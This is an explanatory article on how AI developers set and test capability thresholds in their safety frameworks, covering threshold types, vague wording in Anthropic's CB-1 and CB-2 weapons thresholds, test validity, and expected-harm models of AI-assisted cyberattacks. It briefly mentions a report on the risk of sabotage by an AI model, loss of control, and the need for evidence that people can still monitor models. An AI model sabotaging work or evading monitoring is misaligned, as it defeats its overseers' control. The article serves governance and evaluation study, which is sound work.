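# Setting AI capability thresholds: evidence, expert judgement and precise definitions

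## What a capability threshold is and what it decides

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict release or stop work. Developers set these levels in safety frameworks, which are public policies that list the abilities they worry about and what they will do if a model has one. The most common worries are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

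OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

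### The if-then structure

Astra's case has the form of an if-then commitment. The developer states in advance the level of ability at which continuing without extra protection could be too dangerous, as Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. It also promises that if a model reaches that level, it will add the protection, or halt if the protection looks insufficient. Stating the level early matters because companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

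Only a test can show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and designing one is hard. Suppose the threshold is "can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen". A developer can't check this by having a beginner make one, so it needs an indicator, a measurable result that stands in for the ability, such as the model's score on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Turning a threshold's words into a test is called operationalisation. It includes setting a passing mark and the test conditions, such as which tools the model gets and how many attempts it has.

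What to test depends on the threat model, which describes who could cause what harm with an AI model, and by what steps. Google DeepMind, for example, traces the main paths from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for that harm to occur.

The word "help" in the pathogen example also implies a comparison. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The baseline is the "without it" case, defined by who the people are, what tools they have and the date. The same model can give large or small uplift depending on the baseline. A beginner with a new model may do far better than a beginner with the search engines of 2021, but hardly better than a beginner with last year's chatbot.

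### Who sets thresholds

The practice is only a few years old. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy based on it that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 brought a practice of three companies closer to an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating when severe risks would become intolerable unless the company mitigated them. The UK Government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds.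 Governments made a looser promise. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them: those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

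These documents change often, so any list of thresholds needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* shows five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards. Version 3.0 dropped cyberattacks as a category, after an earlier version had left their threshold undecided, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its levels may change too. Since January 2026, a California law that Anthropic endorsed has required frontier developers to publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices, finds that the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are fuller than before but sometimes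 lack quantitative thresholds.

### Four things a threshold can measure

The Seoul commitments let companies choose whether to define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Four types of threshold have resulted, and they differ mainly in how close they are to the harm and how easy they are to measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A general-purpose model above that figure counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Developers can forecast the figure before training starts, and there is little room to dispute it afterwards. But computation is only an indirect measure of a model's potential for harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier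 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation. A compute threshold would miss that model, while leaving evaluators with many large, harmless ones to examine. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

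Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This type of threshold has become the most common mainly because developers can test a model's capabilities directly. But the tests don't cover conditions outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society could defend itself.

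A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. Other industries have used them for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Risk thresholds are set in terms of what people care about, and in units that allow a comparison between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, the risks are hard to estimate for frontier AI, which lacks the long records and well-understood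 failures that aviation has to work from.

Outcome-based thresholds specify a harmful outcome and the scenarios that lead to it, and the developer then assesses whether the model would make such a scenario possible. One of the outcomes in Meta's framework is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. This approach works fairly well for abilities that have both good and bad uses, because a model does not cross the threshold just by being strong at biology. But the developer has to judge a whole chain of events, most of which happen outside the model. Meta also counts only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on what competitors have already released.

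The type of threshold a developer chooses can change whether the same model reaches it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Developers use labels inconsistently, so a reader has to check what each one measures. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability, while Meta uses it for outcomes.

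### Risk to set the line, capability to decide

It makes sense to set thresholds for both risk and capability if risk is what matters and capability is what developers can test. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A risk model links a limit on risk to a capability threshold by mapping the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. Say a regulator decides how far the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack may rise because of AI. Specialists work through the attack step by step and estimate how that chance grows as AI models get better at biology. The level of ability at which the estimate passes the limit becomes the capability threshold. Testers then only have to find out whether a new model has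 reached that level, so nobody has to estimate the chance of an attack again in the week before a launch. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge what new requirements power plants need.

The argument for basing decisions on capabilities is that risk estimates are poor. The events in question are rare and extreme, with few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates come from modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable. Even with good estimates, someone would have to choose the acceptable level of risk, and older industries have not agreed on one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators accept ranges from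 one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

A developer who considers only whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set the threshold too low, since attackers may lack access or society may have improved its defences. Without a common measure of risk, a company can also easily end up unintentionally tolerating far more danger in one field than in another.

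An explicit limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and the estimates are so uncertain that low ones are easy to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors or dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological weapon, one assessor would estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with the later stages up to release, so that no single person controls the total.

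They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might learn from its risk estimates that a capability threshold is too lax and still keep it, because the capability brings large benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the estimates. This exception is wide, because while estimates stay poor, a company will nearly always have some reason to distrust one it dislikes.

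Risk estimates are still poor. When Anterola and colleagues tried in 2026 to derive common thresholds from expected harm, they could work through an example for cyberattacks, but with inputs they call illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. They also describe companies' existing thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, which suggests that few developers started from a stated limit on risk. Developers have taken up the 2024 recommendation to use capability thresholds, but mostly without the risk limits that were meant to justify them.

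### One line for danger, another for release

A developer may still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds that people often confuse. An *enabling capability threshold* is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. An *acceptable development or deployment threshold* applies once the safeguards are in place and determines whether the developer may release the model or continue training it.

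A model that can talk a beginner through making a pathogen has crossed the enabling threshold. The developer can add filters that block such requests, watch for suspicious accounts and protect the model's files against theft. If skilled testers then fail to extract the instructions, the developer may judge that the model can go on sale, even though it still has the ability. Publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) would be a different decision, because users could then remove the safeguards.

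So the decision depends largely on the second line, which developers word more loosely than the first. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft asks whether they effectively reduce potential harms. This kind of judgement depends on the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society, and no single test score measures all three.

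The baseline for measuring risk also matters. A developer can use a fixed standard, such as that of 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to what already exists. With a fixed standard, a careful company may fall behind competitors who proceed with weaker safeguards. If developers count only added risk, the total can keep growing as many models each add a little without any of them crossing a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. Before it does, it has to check that looser requirements would not make severe harm meaningfully more likely overall. It must also tell the public about the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than that competitor's.

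Thresholds common to all developers would ease this pressure, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, proposes some. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity tracks a model's general capability rather than any specific dangerous ability, so a threshold based on it alone would miss some of the same risks that a compute threshold misses.

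## How vague wording leaves a test result without a meaning

Many capability thresholds describe a degree of help. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Testing a model against this threshold requires deciding how much help is significant. There are several reasonable answers, and each leads to a different operationalisation with its own passing mark. A test result settles whether the model has crossed the threshold only if all the reasonable operationalisations give the same verdict. Otherwise, the developer can say the model is below the threshold and a critic can say it is above, without either being wrong about the evidence.

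Most of the ambiguity comes from a few words. "Significantly" can refer to a ratio, an absolute difference or an amount of time saved. "Meaningful" is no clearer, and *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced an earlier version of the policy, uses "meaningfully assist". "Sufficient" depends on what the help must be sufficient for. In Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that is severe harm, so a tester first needs to know how much harm counts as severe.

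"Basic technical background" is vague about who qualifies. Anthropic's example, an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, covers both a microbiologist who spent a year in a laboratory and a programmer who has never held a pipette. The same model might help the microbiologist finish a procedure but leave the programmer stuck at the start, so the result depends heavily on who is recruited for the test.

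### An invented trial

In a hypothetical trial, 4% of novices working without the model finish a laboratory task that stands in for making a pathogen, and 10% of a similar group finish it with the model. The threshold covers models that "significantly help" novices. If that means at least doubling the success rate, the model has crossed the threshold, since 10% is two and a half times 4%. If it means adding ten percentage points, the model hasn't crossed it, because the rise is six points. The model also hasn't crossed it if significant help means that most novices succeed.

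Testing more people would reduce uncertainty about the success rates, but the dispute is about what the threshold means. Even with a million participants and exact percentages, the three readings would still lead to different conclusions.

If 4% of unaided novices succeed, the model is below the threshold under all three readings when fewer than 8% of aided novices succeed, and above it under all three when more than half do. Between those figures, the verdict depends on the reading. A vague threshold therefore works well enough for very weak and very strong models, but it fails for models near the threshold, where a developer most needs it.

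It is hard to pick the strictest reading because which one is strictest depends on the baseline. If 30% of unaided novices and 45% of aided ones finished, the model would meet the ten-point standard but would not have doubled the share who finished. A developer could take the cautious option and promise to act whenever any reasonable reading is met, but it would then have to list the reasonable readings, which is nearly the same as writing the definition.

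### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with modest training. Its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause damage on the scale of a pandemic. Version 3.1 of the policy, which was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, also defined CB-2 as an ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

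Many kinds of help could fit this wording. If a model reads the literature for a team of virologists and saves them a month, it has helped them significantly in the ordinary sense. On that reading, even models some way behind the best might have crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on testing that accompanied the next model, includes a finding that supports either verdict. Specialists had tested Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, on chemical weapons. They found that it was good at pulling together published research, which would save an attacker time, but that it sometimes made careless errors that would lead to failure. The model helped if saving time is enough, but it may not have if the attacker has to succeed.

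Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 because of the model's limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading scientist, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could significantly help a team that already has one. The verdict makes most sense if Anthropic read "significantly help" as something close to "replace", although the policy did not say that.

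Later verdicts depended on the one for Mythos Preview. For biology, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic was comfortable with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was weaker. Anthropic gave the same argument for Opus 4.8 in May, so it ran only automated tests on that model, without uplift trials or sessions with outside experts. Comparing models this way is sensible and saves effort, but if the original verdict relied on an unstated reading of the threshold, the later ones do too.

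Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 on 26 May, in version 3.3 of the policy, "to better track the threat model of concern". The Opus 4.8 card followed two days later. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently holds back the development of new weapons. The footnotes describe a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but that without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Without the model" means in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

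This is an improvement because people who disagree about a model can now argue over the same question, whether this team could have done the work without hiring one of those specialists. "Functionally substitute" still leaves room for argument, since a substitute might work most of the time but fail at the hardest step.

Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always intended, and believes its earlier arguments that models fell below CB-2 still apply. They do, because they were about whether models could replace scientists. But the revision also changed parts of the threshold that were already reasonably clear. The weapons once had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough. The threshold also now specifies a well-resourced team instead of a moderately resourced one. Requiring the model to replace an expert makes the threshold harder to cross,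 and accepting less damage makes it easier, so whether version 3.3's threshold is harder to cross overall depends on the model.

The wording of CB-1 has not improved in the same way. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has both "significantly help" and "basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic has mostly avoided having to interpret these phrases. It reported that Opus 4.8's test results were "consistent with" a model that could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time, and it applied its protections against weapons misuse. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. In September, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5, again "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

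The vagueness of CB-1 does limited harm for now. Anthropic already applies CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so treating a model as past the threshold adds little burden, and nobody has to prove that it is. The wording of CB-2, however, decides whether further protections are due, because Anthropic has concluded that these models fall below that threshold.

### Words with no measure

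Vague wording can make a verdict unreliable, and so can a test that measures something other than the capability in question or a passing mark that the developer chose after seeing the score. Each fault needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one a report has.

When a threshold has no measure, the developer usually reports a set of scores and then a conclusion in the threshold's own words, without explaining how one leads to the other. Readers can check for this by looking for a result that would have changed the conclusion. If the developer names none, the threshold probably has no measure, even if the report contains many numbers.

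In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic set a mark for "notable capability" on each test. On two long virology tasks the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. On virology questions that include images, the mark was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.470. But the marks don't define how many notable performances add up to significant help, so a reader can't work out the CB-1 verdict even with every score.

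A threshold can include a number and still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of improvement. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement.

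### A measure that does not match the words

A test can have a clear passing mark and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the social science concept of validity to safety frameworks. Validity is the extent to which a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kasirzadeh was writing about the first version of Anthropic's policy, but the question of validity applies to any framework.

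A reader can check for this fault by comparing who does what in the threshold and in the test. CB-1 is about people with basic training who make and use a weapon with a model's help. The virology test involves only a model choosing answers, with no such people and no laboratory. The model's score, more than twice the experts' average, is good evidence of knowledge. It is evidence of significant help only if knowledge is what beginners lack, and they may instead lack practical skill.

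Sometimes a test doesn't measure what its name suggests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic believes the main reason is that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach which the automated grading wrongly penalised. Without that explanation, a reader might have found the zero reassuring. Anthropic says it does not rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

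Developers sometimes admit that their tests do not match their policies. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned, a "6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it used observations and rough predictions instead, and no test could show whether a model met the 6x figure.

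A test that only partly matches the capability in question can still be useful if the developer is clear about what it can show. Anthropic describes its test of designing RNA sequences as "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. A poor score is therefore evidence that a model lacks this ability, but a good score doesn't establish that the model has it.

### A passing mark chosen after the result

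A developer that sets the passing mark after seeing the score can get whichever verdict it prefers. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who know the result and have a launch planned will find standards that allow the launch more natural.

This fault depends on when a change was made, so one report is rarely enough to detect it. The reader also needs the previous report, or the framework in force when testing began, to check whether the test, the mark or the threshold has changed since. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It argued that the new tasks better tested the policy's standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may well be true, but readers could judge the claim only because the original tasks were on record.

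The revision of CB-2 two days before the Opus 4.8 card looks suspicious by this standard, but the evidence that Opus 4.8 needed the new wording to be cleared is weak. It scored below Mythos Preview on most of the biological tests, and Anthropic had already cleared Mythos Preview under the old wording. Anthropic also printed both versions of the threshold side by side, so readers can check the effect of the change.

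The same card has an example of how to change a measure properly. For the RNA test, Anthropic had results from 57 people who had attempted the task since 2018, and it used their 75th-percentile score and their top score as its marks for notable capability. It then found two new scoring methods that separated recent models better. It reported the new scores but applied its marks only to scores from the original method, so that the results stayed comparable with earlier cards. Under the original method, Opus 4.8 missed the lower mark for designing sequences but passed it for predicting how sequences would behave.

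A developer's explanation of a score can also change how the score is interpreted. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview in two of the automated weapons-related evaluations, but Anthropic concluded that neither result indicated a material increase in uplift. The faulty grading in the DNA test is a plausible reason to discount that result. Still, a developer that looks for errors mainly when a score is alarming will end up with a reassuring set of scores, so a reader should check whether the developer examined low scores as closely as high ones.

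A numerical threshold can be set early and still be wrong. Kasirzadeh warns that companies can manipulate numerical thresholds too if nobody has to justify them. For example, a company could argue for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that a system counts as less risky.

### The case for open wording

Anthropic's argument for leaving its thresholds open is that nobody yet knows which tests will matter. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has asked for a strong argument that risks are low, without specifying how to make it. This lets experts consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the threshold.

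In one example from the Opus 4.8 card, models had to predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still package genetic material. To pass, a model had to do better than a standard protein model used without any refinement, and every model from Opus 4.6 onwards did. Anthropic also let the models train on extra data. Several did well with a general protein database but did worse when they also had data on a related virus, which they were free to ignore. Anthropic took this as a sign that models still struggle with strategic reasoning when a task is loosely defined. A rule based on the passing mark would have missed this weakness, which matters a great deal for whether a model could replace a leading scientist.

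This defence only works if the experts give reasons that could later count against their verdict. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview does this reasonably well because Anthropic named particular weaknesses. If a later model no longer has them, Anthropic will need a new argument or a new verdict. If Anthropic had written only "We judged that the help was not significant", it would have made no such commitment.

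It also matters who judges the result. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and the officer's duties include interpreting the policy. Version 3.4 requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases. If it doesn't, Anthropic can conclude that a model is below CB-2 without any outsider checking the reasoning.

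Outsiders often can't check results themselves, because companies tend to rely on internal, proprietary tests. Anterola and colleagues argue that this allows a company to claim safety commitments like its competitors' while using weaker triggers. Anthropic has also expressed doubts about its own judgements, saying in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, so that less would depend on that judgement.

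A developer that wants to keep a loosely worded threshold could test whether experts agree on what it means. Kasirzadeh calls the consistency of a classification across evaluators its reliability. The developer could give two groups of specialists the same evidence and ask each separately for a verdict with written reasons. If the verdicts differ, the groups are either interpreting the threshold or weighing the evidence differently, and their reasons should show which.

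## From a feared harm to a list of testable tasks

One way to avoid words like "significantly" is to derive the capability threshold from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The usual measure of risk is expected harm, which is the average harm per year:

*expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try to extort ten small companies a year. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, there are 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of expected harm. If an AI model then raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 6%, expected harm rises to $45 million, which is $35 million more than without the model.

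A model can raise any of the three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often), "volume uplift" (attackers launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger and better defended victims). Most tests of skill measure only efficacy. A model that writes fraudulent emails no better than a human criminal would look harmless on such a test, even if it let the criminal send a thousand times as many.

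### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe six steps for estimating expected harm. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but think it should also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

**1. Scenario.** The modellers choose which attacks to study, defining each by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues keep those that were common in past incidents, drop unrealistic ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military targets) and add a few that AI might make possible. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks. This is a weakness when setting a threshold, because the estimate leaves out any attack that nobody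 models.

**2. Risk model.** The modellers break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They then split the chance of success into stages.

**3. Baseline.** They estimate the same quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies. To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and spotting three wrong numbers doesn't prove that the other nine were right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, raises the concern that baselines will become harder to measure, because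 attackers will use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace and researchers will struggle to find attacks carried out without it.

**4. Indicators.** The modellers choose indicators for the parts of the risk model that AI could change. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark should resemble the stage it informs, and researchers should accept it as a sound measure. It should also not be saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat on each new model, whereas a trial with human participants is expensive and applies only to the model the participants used. But a benchmark score is less direct evidence of the harm than a trial result.

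**5. Uplift.** Specialists estimate each factor for an attacker whose model can solve tasks up to a given difficulty but usually fails at harder ones, and they repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. Joining their answers gives a curve from test results to probabilities, so a test result is enough to estimate the factors for a new model.

**6. Aggregation.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the specialists' ranges and combines them into a range of possible yearly harm. This supports claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $50 million a year". Murray and colleagues warn that the total will probably be too low if a few extreme attacks cause most of the harm, because the specialists' ranges describe uncertainty about the average.

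To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with the limit on harm and uses the curve to find the task difficulty at which a model would reach it. In the extortion example, suppose a model that solves medium tasks adds $8 million in harm a year and a model that solves hard tasks adds $35 million. If the limit for this scenario is $20 million, the threshold lies between medium and hard tasks. The developer can then define the threshold in terms of those tasks instead of "significant help".

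The limit for one scenario has to come from a limit for the whole field. Otherwise a model could add $15 million of harm in each of ten scenarios, staying under a $20 million limit for each but adding $150 million in total.

### Stages that an attacker must complete

Few people could say with confidence whether 2% or 4% of extortion attempts succeed. It is easier to estimate the chance of getting into a company's network, and then the chance of spreading to its important machines. Murray and colleagues therefore work backwards from the harm, asking what has to happen for it to occur, and split the process into stages until a specialist can estimate each one. They leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary, and avoid counting the same failure under two stages.

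Splitting too far makes the estimate worse. Specialists who each consider one narrow step may have different attacks in mind, and their combined answers may describe an attack that could never happen. A detailed list of routes also leaves some out, while an expert who estimates whether the attacker will get in can allow for all of them. If there is good data on the overall result, it is usually better to use that than to split further.

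If the attacker needs every stage, the probabilities multiply. Suppose that 40% of attackers get into the network, 10% of those spread to the important machines, and 50% of those make the victim pay:

*0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%*

Each of these probabilities is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages. The 10% is the chance that an attacker who is already inside will spread, and the chance for attackers in general could be quite different.

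This calculation shows which ability to test. Doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the total, but some stages have far more room to improve. If a model made every break-in succeed, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 5%. If it made every victim pay, the rate would rise to 4%. If it made every attempt to spread through the network succeed, the rate would rise to 20%. In general, improving a stage with probability *p* can multiply the total by at most 1/*p*, so improving the hardest stage can raise the total most.

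A model that adds little harm could therefore cross a threshold based only on break-ins, while a model that adds a lot could stay below it. A good test would give the model control of one machine in a simulated company network and measure how often it takes over the rest. The developer would also have to repeat the analysis as models improve, because once a model succeeds at spreading 90% of the time, breaking in becomes the hardest stage and the test should change.

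### Stages with alternative routes

Sometimes an attacker can complete a stage in several ways. Say a fraudulent email gets the attacker into the network 25% of the time and a known software flaw does so 20% of the time. The attacker can try both, and fails only if both fail. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 minus the product of the failures:

*1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40, or 40%*

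The advice about what to test changes when a stage has several routes, because a model only has to improve one of them. If it raises the success rate for software flaws from 20% to 80%, the chance of getting in rises to 85%, but a test of email writing would not detect the change. A developer should therefore test every plausible route and focus on the one the model makes easiest. It should also not treat the stage as having only one route, since that makes the attack look harder than it is.

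### A calculation for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this approach to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add through cyberattacks. Their baseline was an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a baseline built on reported losses alone would be far lower.

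Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack, ranging from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) to sabotage on a national scale. For each type, they estimated how many extra attempts the model would cause if the public could use it, and how many of those would succeed. Their baseline for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, is 50,000 attempts a year. They assumed 10% more attempts because of AI, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per success:

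*5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion*

The 60% comes from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Adding up all ten types gives about $67.9 billion of extra harm a year.

The total harm depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues define exposure as the harm under a given form of release relative to the harm under public access. They compare the results with $1 billion, the amount above which a California law, SB 53, counts damage from a single incident as catastrophic. The total under public access is $67.9 billion, so a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% to stay below $1 billion.

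| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Added yearly harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 200% | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through an online service | 100% | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with stronger safety filters | 45–60% | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
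| Vetted customers only | 0.1–9% | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to zero | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Exposure varies within a row because some attackers are harder to keep out than others. Anterola and colleagues assume that low-skilled criminals rarely get through identity checks, while government hackers can often pose as a legitimate company.

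### Which conclusions survive

The total baseline comes from outside research, but most of the other inputs are priors, or initial estimates, that Anterola and colleagues based on their own judgement. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the exposure percentages. They disclose all this and warn against using the numbers in release decisions without independent validation.

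They also assume that defensive uses of AI prevent no harm, although a model that finds security flaws can help companies fix them. This assumption could greatly affect the total, because $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, where the authors believe AI defences are most mature. If defences prevented half of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion, and if they prevented all of it, to about $18 billion.

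The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year is fairly robust. It holds at the lowest baseline, where the added harm is $13.6 billion, and if defenders neutralise all the common attacks. It also holds if both are true, since a fifth of $18.25 billion is about $3.7 billion.

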